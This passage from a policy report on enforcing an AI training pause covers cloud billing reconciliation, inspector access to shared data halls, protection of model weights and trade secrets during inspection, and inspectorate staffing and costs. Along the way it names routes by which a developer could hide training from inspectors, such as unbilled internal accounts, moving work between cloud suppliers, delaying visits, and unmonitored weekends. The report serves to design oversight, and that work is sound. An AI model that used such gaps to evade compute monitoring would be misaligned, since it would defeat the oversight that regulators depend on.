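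After the handover, any training that inspectors detect on those five rows may be legal. If a pause bound only Anthropic and Anthropic gave up Colossus 1, SpaceXAI could train its own models there. So inspectors would need to find out whether the new customer was secretly working for the paused developer.

Inspectors cannot rely on the customer's name and billing address, because customers can falsify both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, notes this problem and suggests borrowing the deeper checks that banks carry out on high-risk clients, including who ultimately owns the company. Inspectors should also ask who is paying and whether the developer has transferred any models to the new customer's account.

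### When capacity is elastic

With elastic capacity, a customer orders machines for a few hours or days, and the cloud company's software picks them from a pool. The same rack might serve the developer at noon and a bank at one o'clock. A seal can show that nobody has opened the rack, but it gives little evidence of which customer is using it, so inspectors have to rely mainly on the cloud company's account records.

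Cloud companies bill customers for chips and hours and monitor the power and traffic of their clusters, though they generally cannot inspect customers' code and data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, it is very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing information. But the cloud company could alter it, or let the developer use chips through an unbilled internal account. Inspectors should therefore check the accounts against the whole pool of chips, including those the cloud company uses itself.

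The table shows one day's account for an invented pool of 50,000 chips.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total possible | 1,200,000 |
| Billed to the paused developer | −180,000 |
| Billed to other customers | −840,000 |
| Used by the cloud company | −60,000 |
| Idle or under repair | −90,000 |
| Unaccounted | 30,000 |

The missing 30,000 chip-hours equal 1,250 chips running all day. That many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine days. Even if the total balanced, the cloud company might have listed some of the developer's hours under another name. Inspectors can check for this much as they check the job logs, by picking 300 combinations of machine and hour at random and asking which account had each machine at that hour. They might spot a false entry if a machine listed as idle was drawing full power. The cloud company could replace other customers' names with code numbers and let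 an independent auditor keep the key.

The request for records could warn the developer. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses its support roles in a customer's account, it records this in CloudTrail, a log the customer can read. Inspectors should get account records from AWS's own billing systems instead.

One cloud company's accounts cover only part of a developer's computing. Anthropic treats its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Forlini reports that Anthropic's software assigns work to different chips at different cloud companies. A developer could stop training at Amazon and continue at Google. The inspectorate therefore needs the same daily figures from every supplier, in a common format, so it can add them up.

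Keeping the paused developer out of shared pools and giving it fixed racks would be easier. That would leave it short of capacity when customer demand rose suddenly, so the inspectorate could allow a small elastic reserve. With a reserve of 1,000 chips across all suppliers, the developer would need 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP even if it misused every chip. A reserve of that size would be too large if the ban started at 10^24 FLOP.

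### What other tenants could object to

Other tenants expect privacy and may not want government inspectors walking past their machines. AWS does not let even its own customers tour its data centers, because visitors would get close to many other customers' equipment. Equinix, a large colocation company, bans photography and video to keep its tenants anonymous.

Neither rule has to prevent monitoring. Equinix keeps a camera inside each customer's cage, pointed at the door and recording around the clock. The inspectorate could likewise place its cameras inside the developer's boundary, facing the developer's racks, with screens to block the view of neighbouring rows.

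Inspections should not endanger the security certifications that tenants need to serve hospitals, card companies or government agencies, provided inspectors follow rules similar to those auditors already accept for other outsiders. The certifying bodies ought to confirm this before a pause. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an AWS employee has to request and justify each visit. Visitors have an escort, and their permission covers only certain areas for a limited time. Auditors may watch camera footage, test door controls and examine equipment. Inspectors would probably have to be US citizens to enter AWS's GovCloud, a separate service for sensitive government work, since AWS admits only employees who are citizens.

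The same rules can prevent a surprise inspection. At CoreSite, another colocation company, the customer's administrator has to authorise a visit at least 48 hours ahead and can cancel someone's access at any time. A developer with that power could delay an inspector for two days. Inspectors should have long-term access from the first day of the pause, and the contract should prevent the developer from revoking it. Their escorts should work for the landlord or cloud company, and one should be on duty at all hours.

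A cloud company might offer its existing audit reports instead. AWS publishes its reports about six weeks after the period they cover ends, and a short pause could be over by then. The reports also cover security controls, not who is training a model.

Bank regulators have already had to negotiate access to a cloud company. Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019, which *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. An Amazon employee escorted them. They could read certain documents on company laptops but take nothing away, PYMNTS reported. When they later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the regulator would store and use the data, who would see it and for how long, according to Banking Dive. The data rules in an AI access law should therefore also cover records that inspectors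 take from cloud companies.

European law gives regulators a stronger position. The *DORA regulation* (2022), which covers the digital systems of financial companies, allows an overseer to enter the premises of important technology suppliers. For critical services, banks' contracts must also give the bank and its regulator unrestricted rights of access and inspection. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. A pause contract could likewise give inspectors direct access to the developer's rows and an independent auditor's report on the rest of the hall.

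The remaining objection is downtime. Racks with two power supplies can run on one while electricians fit a meter to the other, and clamp-on meters may not require disconnection. Moving customers off the 160 chips at the edge of the boundary is more disruptive. The cloud company should choose when to move them, and the developer should pay any compensation, since these customers have no part in the pause.

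A separate hall avoids most of these problems, but cloud companies may resist building one. AWS's *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements* argues that locked cages and separate buildings add little protection against remote attacks, while raising costs and limiting backup options. The security argument doesn't apply here, because inspectors want separation to tell whose chips are running. The cost argument still matters for existing halls, where moving equipment within the room is likely to be cheaper.

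New buildings may make the choice easier. Anthropic has begun leasing capacity in data centers that partners will run for it, and Macquarie (2026) announced a venture to build sites with Anthropic as the anchor tenant. An anchor tenant may still share a site with other tenants, so the lease should specify who else can move in and require separate meters for them.

Landlords of older buildings can add similar clauses when leases come up for renewal. They may be liable under US export controls, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq, so they already have a reason to ask who owns and uses the AI chips they host, including through subtenants. The clauses should also cover the landlord's own staff. Equinix does not ask permission before entering a cage for service orders and installations unless the tenant has set a restriction, according to its *Other operational changes* (2026). During a pause,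 the landlord should tell the inspectors before anyone opens the developer's cage, and an inspector should be present when it is opened.

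## Protecting trade secrets and model weights during inspection

An inspector who can tell whether a developer is training a model may also learn how the developer trains its models. At the example site, inspectors need to see very little to check the 400 idle racks, but more to check the 1,000 racks that keep serving customers. Every extra record or device gives a rival company or a foreign intelligence service another way to reach the developer's secrets.

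### Stolen weights and leaked know-how

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has a working model. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. During a pause, a thief could also keep training the stolen model somewhere the inspectors have no authority.

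*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, gives the thief no finished model but can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, so such know-how is most valuable to a serious competitor. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained eight months' worth of a developer's methods might therefore halve the cost of its next training run. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at the assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would save about $350 million.

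Model weights are easier to protect than trade secrets such as training methods because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. If the inspectorate's only data line out of the building carried 10 kilobits a second, sending the model over it would take 51 years. A 1,000-character description of a training method would take less than a second.

That line could carry the data from the site's 70 row meters, at two readings a second, but not the video from the 40 cameras. At 2 megabits a second each, the cameras would need a line fast enough to carry the whole model out in less than two and a half days. The inspectorate should therefore store its footage on site and send out only alerts and a few still images.

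### What inspectors could learn at each level

| Access | What an inspector could learn | Use to a competitor | Use to a foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Types and numbers of chips, deliveries, repairs | Size and timing of expansion | Suppliers to infiltrate |
| Server hall | Rack layout, cooling, cabling, anything on a screen | How the developer links its chips | Where to hide a device |
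| Sensor data | Power and traffic over time | Customer demand, length of training rounds | When the site is busiest |
| Job logs | Names and sizes of models, schedules, customers' prompts | Research priorities and release plans | Private conversations; which racks hold the best model |
| Code | Training methods and data preparation | Know-how for its own models | The same, plus software flaws to exploit |
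| Weights | The complete model | A working copy | A working copy to adapt for its own purposes |

Know-how can leak at any of these levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone can pick up certain methods from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector might learn something valuable while waiting in a researcher's office, without asking for code. Inspectors should question staff in a meeting room and stay out of research areas unless they have a specific reason to enter.

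### How inspection creates new ways in

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways to attack model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how, including bribery, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hidden devices and suppliers with access to information. Inspectors could increase the risk of each of these.

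The 20 experts consulted worried most about people. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail an inspector as easily as an employee. A dozen inspectors would add little to the number of insiders at a large developer. Google, for example, named more than 1,200 contributors to Gemini. But the developer would not have chosen the inspectors, and an inspector who moves between sites may know the secrets of several rivals.

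Inspectors' instruments pose a security risk because they are small computers that outsiders have built and placed next to valuable machines. The risk is fairly small for a meter clamped around a power cable, which has no data connection to the chips. It is much greater for a network tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a design in which the tap would normally sit where the data center has already decrypted incoming traffic. The inspectorate's devices should have their own network, with no route into the developer's.

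The inspectorate's headquarters would also be an attractive target because a thief could get chip registers, building plans, cable maps and lists of unresolved faults for every developer under inspection in one break-in. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate information and power. The inspectorate can limit the damage by keeping each developer's records on a separate system, leaving raw data at the site and deleting whatever it no longer needs.

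### How secure the inspectorate has to be

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, based on the strength of the attack each level should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to know-how.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
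| SL3 | Criminal groups, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met SL3. In March 2026, a nonprofit task force published a first draft of the requirements for SL5, which it aims to make achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in enclaves whose hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that copying a model out would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

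The inspectorate has to be at least as secure as the sites it inspects. If a developer at SL4 sent its job logs to an inspectorate at SL2, a thief would attack the inspectorate.

Some of the draft's other measures would hinder inspectors. It calls for encrypted links between chips, which would make a tap's samples unreadable without the keys. It also calls for dedicated equipment to stop spies from analysing a building's power lines, but this equipment could smooth out the regular pulse that inspectors would look for when using a power meter to detect training. Inspectors would need their meters on the chips' side of that equipment, inside the protected area, and would have to retest them whenever the developer changed the power supply.

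### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar conflict, because a factory under suspicion may have legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, one member state can request an inspection in another, but the inspected state can limit what inspectors see. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also limit inspectors to a set share of the buildings, which they choose at random.

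Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not being used to violate the treaty, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The treaty's confidentiality rules are as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. An AI access law could likewise put its confidentiality rules in the statute, so that the inspectorate could not quietly loosen them.

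These limits would suit a data center, but each has a drawback. If the operator could choose any 70 racks to cover, those racks could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days without inspectors seeing them. Covered racks would therefore need their own power meters. Random selection works better when inspectors repeat it. If they may enter six of 30 storerooms, they have an 80 percent chance of missing the one that matters. If they choose again every week, the chance of missing it ten weeks in a row is 11 percent.

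The treaty's timetable would be too slow for a pause. An inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and the 400 idle racks could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. Inspectors and the operator should therefore agree on every cover and restricted area before the pause starts.

### Instruments that give only a result

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and reports only a conclusion. For example, a sealed box could search a row meter's readings for the pulse of training and show a green or red light once a day. The readings would stay inside the box, so nobody could use them to work out customer demand.

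Inspectors who see only a red or green light lose the chance to investigate, and a red light alone would not help anyone explain a false alarm. A meter stuck on green would be worse, because inspectors could not tell it from a working meter at a site that was following the rules. They would still have to test the meter with known training runs, as they would Kimpson's monitor. The box could also keep its raw readings under two locks, one for each side, so that both sides could open it together after an alarm.

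Belfield describes a proposal that reveals even less, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, so the method suits chips that are switched on but supposed to be idle. It would not help with racks serving customers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a receipt for each workload that keeps the workload's content private. A developer could combine these receipts to prove that none of its work contributed to a training run above a given size, and that the receipts account for all its chips' capacity. Inspectors would see no code or weights, but they would have to trust the hardware that issued the receipts.

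### Analysis that stays on site

Inspectors can also check data without taking it away. The *Fingerprinting* design relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash. The procedure has four steps:

1. A tap computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves the cluster and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
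2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator delivers the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Machines there confirm that the data match the hashes and check whether the work was allowed. The inspectors receive the result but do not see the data.

If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared in 2026, but the paper estimates that a prototype would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

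Inspectors can confirm what the operator declared, but they can no longer browse freely, so they will not come across an odd file name that leads them to ask a new question. The tap monitors only outside connections, so it would make the results of a forbidden run harder to smuggle out but would not directly stop the run. Both sides must also trust the secure facility, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such trust "a tall order" between rival states. Inside one country, a court could appoint someone to run the facility, which both sides may find easier to accept.

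### Devices that both sides have examined

The operator will worry that a meter contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectorate will worry that the operator has tampered with it. Examining the device together helps, but the *Fingerprinting* paper cites a 2026 survey which found that no single technique can prove a chip free of hidden flaws planted by a highly capable adversary. The paper's design therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only the expected hashes are leaving.

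For simpler instruments, the inspectorate could bring twice as many as it needs and let the operator choose half at random to take apart. If one device in the batch had a hidden transmitter, the operator would have a 50 percent chance of picking it. With five such devices, the chance of finding at least one would be about 97 percent. But the operator would also learn exactly how the devices work, which would help it disguise its activity from them. Once the remaining devices are installed, both sides should seal them, and neither should open one alone.

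### Rules for the inspectors

Under the draft SL5 standard, at least two authorised people must always be present wherever someone could reach protected information. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort, who logs everything the visitor does. If inspectors followed these rules, a corrupt inspector would find it much harder to plant a device or photograph a screen. But a team working in pairs can check fewer places, and an escort could warn colleagues where the inspectors are heading. The escort should therefore have no contact with the research staff during a visit.

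Vetting can exclude people with obvious ties to a competitor or a foreign government. It also slows recruitment, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 without government help. Developers should be able to object to an inspector with a conflict of interest, but only a limited number of times. Without a limit, a developer could keep rejecting the inspectors who understood its systems best.

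Logging which records inspectors open makes leaks easier to trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps", deliberately false details that help identify who leaked a document. Both methods can weaken an inspection. A developer that reads the logs will know which job the inspectors suspect, so a court or independent auditor should hold the logs until the case is closed. Inspectors also need to know that no false detail affects the facts they are checking.

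The last protection is criminal punishment for inspectors who disclose secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. In more serious cases, prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act, which carries up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A pause statute should extend the Trade Secrets Act offence to contractors, since the Act mainly covers federal staff. It should also state that inspectors may report violations to the inspectorate and the courts even if the evidence contains a trade secret, because a cautious inspector might otherwise leave out the most important fact.

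### Whether inspectorates leak

The best-documented case comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Convention. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerns two former inspectors who had worked on the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack at Douma, Syria, in 2018. One gave university professors a USB drive that he said held only public material, but a forensic examination found documents and images on it from the OPCW's most secret category. The other kept discussing secret information about the case with OPCW staff after he had left.

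Both men had signed secrecy agreements that remained in force after they left. An assessment by the first inspector appeared on a website in 2019, but investigators did not have enough evidence that either man had sent it. The second had openly challenged the OPCW's final findings. The investigators came from outside the organisation, but its director general appointed them and both men refused to cooperate, so their report gives mainly one side of a bitter dispute.

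The case involved evidence about an attack rather than a company's secrets, so we can learn little from it about how often inspectors sell commercial information. But it shows that signed agreements may not stop an inspector who believes the public is being misled. Blocking USB drives would have prevented one of the two disclosures, and a trusted way to record disagreement might have reduced the motive for both.

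News agencies often quote the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran soon after member states receive them. Any of those governments could be the source, so the leaks are not evidence that inspectors give away operators' secrets. There seems to be no comparable public leak involving the NRC's resident inspectors. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may never find out that a rival has learned one of its methods, and few reactor secrets would be worth as much to a competitor as a new way to train AI.

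### The developers' objection and the case for shutdown

Developers can argue that a leak during a months-long pause would be permanent. If the pause binds only one company, a leaked method could help its rivals overtake it while it is paused. Stolen weights would also harm the public, because someone beyond the inspectors' reach could resume the training that the pause had stopped. A foreign intelligence service willing to spend $1 billion on one operation might find a new, hastily staffed inspectorate easier to penetrate than the developer. On this view, inspection could make the world less safe even if every inspector were honest.

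The risk of leaking trade secrets or model weights is a strong objection to inspectors who read code or handle weights, but a much weaker one to inspectors who only check a shutdown. If 400 racks are idle, for example, the operator can remove their drives before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then count the chips, run their own test calculation and seal the racks without seeing any job logs, code or weights. Anyone who stole the inspectors' records would learn only where the chips were and that they were switched off.

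Inspectors need to see more only when the developer wants to keep more running.

| Activity still permitted | What inspectors need | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chip counts, seals, cameras, row meters | Size and layout of the site |
| Inference on racks with slow connections | Also sealed network ports and power patterns | Customer demand |
| Inference on racks with fast connections | Also traffic counters, job logs and re-run samples | Customers' prompts; weights on the trusted machine |
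| Small training runs | Also saved copies of the model and its training data | Training methods; weights of unfinished models |
| RL and other research on frontier models | Also code, staff interviews and internal messages | Nearly everything |

The developer loses business by protecting its privacy. Switching off the 1,000 running racks as well would cost about $8.6 million a day at the assumed rent. Slow connections between racks would cost much less and still keep inspectors away from the code, but they would not prevent small training runs inside a single rack.

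The developer could also choose different rows of the table for different racks. It could lock the weights of its newest model in a sealed store and serve customers with an older one, whose weights and methods would be worth less to a thief. Inspectors could then re-run samples from the older model's logs without having access to the newest one.

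## Staffing and cost of round-the-clock coverage

Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people. A full round-the-clock team at the example site would have about 25 people and cost $7.5 to $15 million a year. Idling 400 racks for two to four days costs the developer the same amount. The data center staffing and cost figures below are planning estimates, which readers can check against the published budgets of nuclear inspectorates.

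### From hours to people

An inspector on a 40-hour week has 2,080 working hours a year. Leave, holidays, sickness and training take up about eight weeks, which leaves 1,760 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so

people per post = 8,760 / 1,760 = 4.98

The example site needs four inspectors on duty at all times. One watches the meters, cameras and alarms in a control room, one checks the gate, and two patrol the halls as a pair for security. Staffing those four posts around the clock takes 20 inspectors. A site chief, a deputy, two data analysts and an instrument technician bring the team to 25.

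A staff of 20 inspectors has almost no reserve. Covering the four posts takes 4,380 eight-hour shifts a year, and 20 people can work 4,400. If one inspector left and the job stayed vacant for a year, the other 19 would each have to work ten or eleven extra shifts.

Even 1,760 hours may be optimistic. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the average at 1,481 hours a year, after subtracting general administrative tasks as well as leave and training. At that rate, each post needs 5.9 people. If shifts overlap by half an hour so that inspectors can brief their replacements, each post needs another 548 hours a year.

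### What the example site would cost

The estimate uses a cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per person per year, including benefits and a share of the cost of the inspectorate's managers, lawyers, computers and offices. The NRC charges $337 an hour for its staff's work, or about $499,000 for a year of 1,481 hours. Salaries and benefits account for about $228,000 of that. An inspectorate that had to compete with AI companies for engineers would probably pay near the top of the range.

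The table shows how the estimate changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | People | Cost per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Four posts, 1,760 hours per inspector | 25 | $7.5–15 |
| One inspector on patrol instead of two | 20 | $6–12 |
| Half-hour handovers | 27 | $8.1–16.2 |
| 1,481 hours per inspector | 29 | $8.7–17.4 |
| A second gate | 30 | $9–18 |
| 144 false alarms a day | 35 | $10.5–21 |

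The table's last row shows the extra staff that a poor alarm would require. If the software judged every five minutes of readings separately, meters on the 50 running rows would raise about 144 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes per alarm, investigating them would take 48 hours of inspectors' time a day, or two more round-the-clock posts staffed by ten people. Kimpson and colleagues' test of a full day's readings has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Running it daily on 50 meters would produce about 0.05 false alarms a day, or one every 20 days. The site could then do without the ten extra people, but inspectors might learn of a real run up to a day later.

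### Covering nights with fewer people

Two residents on weekday shifts could replace the full team if cameras and meters sent alarms to a center that served many sites. A center with two people on duty at all hours needs ten staff and perhaps two supervisors, which adds 0.4 of a person per site if 30 sites share it. A roving team costs even less. Two pairs of inspectors can make 220 visits a year, enough to visit four sites about once a week, if they spend half their working days at sites and the rest travelling and writing reports.

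| Arrangement | People per site | Cost per site per year (millions) | Hours a week with an inspector present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four posts at all hours | 25 | $7.5–15 | 168 |
| Two daytime residents and a shared alarm center | 2.4 | $0.7–1.4 | 40 |
| Roving team, before travel costs | 1 | $0.3–0.6 | About 8 |

The two cheaper arrangements depend on the alarms because nobody from the inspectorate would be in the building for the 64 hours from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. In that time, the 400 idle racks could perform about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If every alarm failed, undetected use over one such weekend could violate a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP, but not one that started at 10^25.

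If the alarms work, the inspectorate needs someone who can get there in time. A single row of 20 racks takes eight days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an inspector could drive in the next morning. All 1,000 running racks together would take only about four hours, so the inspectorate would need either an inspector on call nearby or slow connections that prevent the racks from training one model together.

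The IAEA has already approved similar software to review camera images at seven facilities in Canada, and it reports that the software substantially reduces the time its inspectors spend on the task. The agency's seals and cameras have a long track record, but nobody has yet tested a training alarm at a working data center.

A new inspectorate should therefore start with the full team. During the first month or two, inspectors could set off the alarms at night and time the response. If the alarms proved reliable, the inspectorate could switch to daytime residents at sites where the idle racks were sealed and the running ones had slow connections.

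The operator can also reduce night work by accepting deliveries and sending out repairs only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If the gate is sealed and on camera overnight, the gate post needs 2.5 people instead of five. Chips that fail overnight would have to wait until morning, which should be a minor problem if the operator keeps some spare capacity.

### Equipment and the first six months

An inspectorate has to pay for new inspectors while they train. The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors takes six months, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. If training AI data center inspectors took as long, the inspectorate would spend $3.75 to $7.5 million on the example site's team before its first regular shift.

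| Start-up item | Estimated cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| 70 row meters at $10,000 each, installed | $0.7 |
| 40 cameras at $5,000 each | $0.2 |
| Seals and locks | $0.1 |
| Trusted machine for re-running samples | $0.3–4 |
| Secure office, storage and separate network | $1 |
| Opening and checking all 1,400 racks | $0.5 |
| Six months of training for 25 people | $3.75–7.5 |
| Total | $6.5–14 |

The price of the trusted machine varies widely because a small model can run on one server, while a frontier model may need a whole rack. The figure for checking the racks assumes eight people working for 22 days at the NRC's hourly rate.

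Start-up therefore costs almost as much as a year of inspections, and would cost more than three times as much as the inspections during a three-month pause. This is a good reason to train a core team before any pause and to move equipment from one site to the next.

Equipment also wears out. If the instruments and the trusted machine last five years, the inspectorate should set aside $0.5 to $1.2 million a year to replace them. The IAEA also has to replace its assets, and it expects that from the late 2020s this will cost more than the funding it has received for it in the past.

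### Thirty sites compared with existing inspectorates

If a pause covered 30 sites like the example, the inspectorate would need 750 people and $225 to $450 million a year, plus $195 to $420 million in start-up costs. The number of sites depends on the size of the run the inspectorate wants to rule out, and many sites would be smaller than the example. With full teams at ten sites and daytime residents at the other 20, the inspectorate would need about 300 people and $90 to $180 million a year.

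Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, four of the largest buyers of computing hardware, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend $450 million in less than six hours.

However, 750 people is a large staff compared with existing inspectorates. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests $892 million and 2,606 full-time staff to regulate every commercial reactor in the country, along with nuclear fuel plants, waste and medical uses of radioactive material. Work on operating reactors accounts for $373 million and 1,276 staff of that total. Thirty full teams at data centers could cost more than the NRC's programme for operating reactors.

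The difference comes from the night shifts. In 2025, NRC staff spent an average of 5,081 hours per reactor site on inspection and related work, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. At $337 an hour, that work costs about $1.7 million per site. A 43-day government shutdown left some inspections unfinished that year, but staff worked at almost the same pace in the first half of 2026. Even one round-the-clock post takes 8,760 hours a year, and the example site has four. At the NRC's rate, the four would cost $11.8 million, which is close to the middle of the estimate.

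The number of inspectors needed to staff each post depends on how many hours the site operates. A slaughterhouse that must have an inspector present whenever it operates needs only about 1.2 inspectors per post if it runs 40 hours a week. A data center that never closes needs about four times as many.

The IAEA's costs suggest that 25 people may be too few. In 2023, it had €190 million for safeguards, including extra contributions, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. That is about €13,300 per field day, compared with an estimated $1,700 to $3,400 per shift at the example site. The IAEA spends much of this money on travel, laboratories and analysts who compare each state's reports with other evidence. A resident inspector does not travel, and chips need no laboratory, so the example site should cost much less per day. But someone still has to compare its logs with sales records,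 rental contracts and accounts from other sites. If that took five more analysts per site, the cost would rise to between $9 and $18 million a year.

Cutting the team later would save less than one would expect from these averages. Between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the NRC lost about 7 percent of the staff whose hours it uses to calculate its hourly rate, but the budget used in the same calculation fell by only 3.3 percent. The NRC had to raise the rate from $318 to $337 because it was spreading nearly the same overhead over fewer hours.

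### Who pays, and what that does to independence

The developer could pay the inspectorate under a contract, as Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. This is the quickest way to start, and the cost would be very small for the developer. But an inspectorate that depends on one client has a reason to avoid upsetting it, so the contract should require the developer to deposit the money for the whole pause in advance, with a court or an independent trustee paying the inspectors. For one year at the example site, the deposit would be $14 to $29 million, including start-up.

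The government could instead charge the industry, as it does for nuclear power. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. In fiscal year 2026, each operating reactor owes $5.55 million, and companies also pay by the hour for inspections and licence reviews. The owners cannot choose their inspectors or negotiate the fee. For an AI inspectorate, a fixed fee would be better than an hourly one, because an operator that pays by the hour can complain about the cost of a long investigation.

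The NRC can spread its costs over 95 reactors, but a pause may bind only one developer. If that developer's fees were the inspectorate's only income, the inspectors would lose their jobs when the pause ended, so they would have a reason to prolong it. A levy on every company with large AI clusters would remove most of that incentive. Raising $450 million would take about 0.06 percent of what the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026. Companies that had not paused would object to paying for a rival's inspectors, although they would benefit from proof that the rival had stopped.

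Taxpayers could also fund the inspectorate, which would avoid reliance on industry money but leave it dependent on annual budgets. Industry fees do not remove that dependence either, since Congress must appropriate the money before the NRC can spend it. The NRC expects to collect 85 percent of its 2027 budget in fees, yet it requested 8 percent less than in 2026 and listed reducing the regulatory burden among its priorities. The same request would cut the budget of its inspector general, who investigates complaints about the agency's own work, by 24 percent.

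A shutdown like the one in 2025, which lasted 43 days, would be a serious problem during a pause, because the 400 idle racks could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 40 days. Congress should therefore fund inspections for the whole pause at the start, in an account that the inspectorate can keep using if other agencies close.

The government and the operator could also split the costs. Under federal law, the government pays for meat inspectors' regular hours and the plant pays for overtime and holidays. Under the same rule, a data center's operator would pay for most of the coverage, because 128 of the 168 hours in a week fall outside a normal 40-hour schedule. The operator would then have a strong incentive to argue that night shifts were unnecessary.

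Equipment can come from donors too. Twenty-three countries and the European Commission support the IAEA with money, equipment, research and access to facilities for training. An AI inspectorate could also borrow chips for its trusted machine. It should not borrow them from the paused developer, which might have tampered with them, or from a competitor that would gain from an accusation.

### The cost of idle chips

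The pause costs far more than the inspectors. The table compares the daily costs at the example site, with computing valued at the assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent.

| Item | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, analysts and supervisors | $21,000–41,000 |
| Replacing worn-out equipment | $1,300–3,300 |
| 400 idle racks | $3.5 million |
| Another 680 racks switched off because inspectors cannot verify their work | $5.9 million |

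The 400 racks would stand idle in any pause the developer actually observed, with or without inspectors. The developer should therefore count the cost of idling them as a cost of the pause, not of inspection. Switching them off also saves money on electricity. They use about 62 megawatts at full load, including cooling and conversion losses. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, the saving is about $105,000 a day, more than twice the cost of the inspectors.

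Rent may overstate what the developer loses. If several developers paused at once and offered their chips to other customers, rents would fall. A lower estimate counts only the value the chips lose as they age. If a rack costs $4 million and lasts five years, the 400 racks lose about $880,000 in value a day, which is still more than 20 times the cost of the inspectors. But neither estimate includes the business a developer loses if a competitor releases a better model during the pause.

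Losing the use of the 680 racks in the earlier example of a 100-day ban is a cost of inspection, because more precise methods would let them keep serving customers. Keeping them in service would save the developer more in three days than the whole team costs in a year, even at the higher estimate.

Understaffing could also be expensive at the end of the pause. Inspectors have to remove their seals before the operator can restart the idle racks, and each day of delay costs the developer another $3.5 million. Ten extra inspectors for a month would cost $250,000 to $500,000, which is less than the developer would lose from four hours of delay.

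## Recruiting and keeping competent inspectors

Four sites like the example would need 100 inspectors, most of whom would not have to know how to train a frontier model. An inspectorate could probably hire about 96 of them at ordinary federal pay, but it would have to compete with AI developers for the other four. Time is the harder constraint, because a pause could end before new recruits are qualified. Judging by the NRC's figures, it takes about ten months to get a recruit from the start of hiring to basic qualification.

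### Skills and pay

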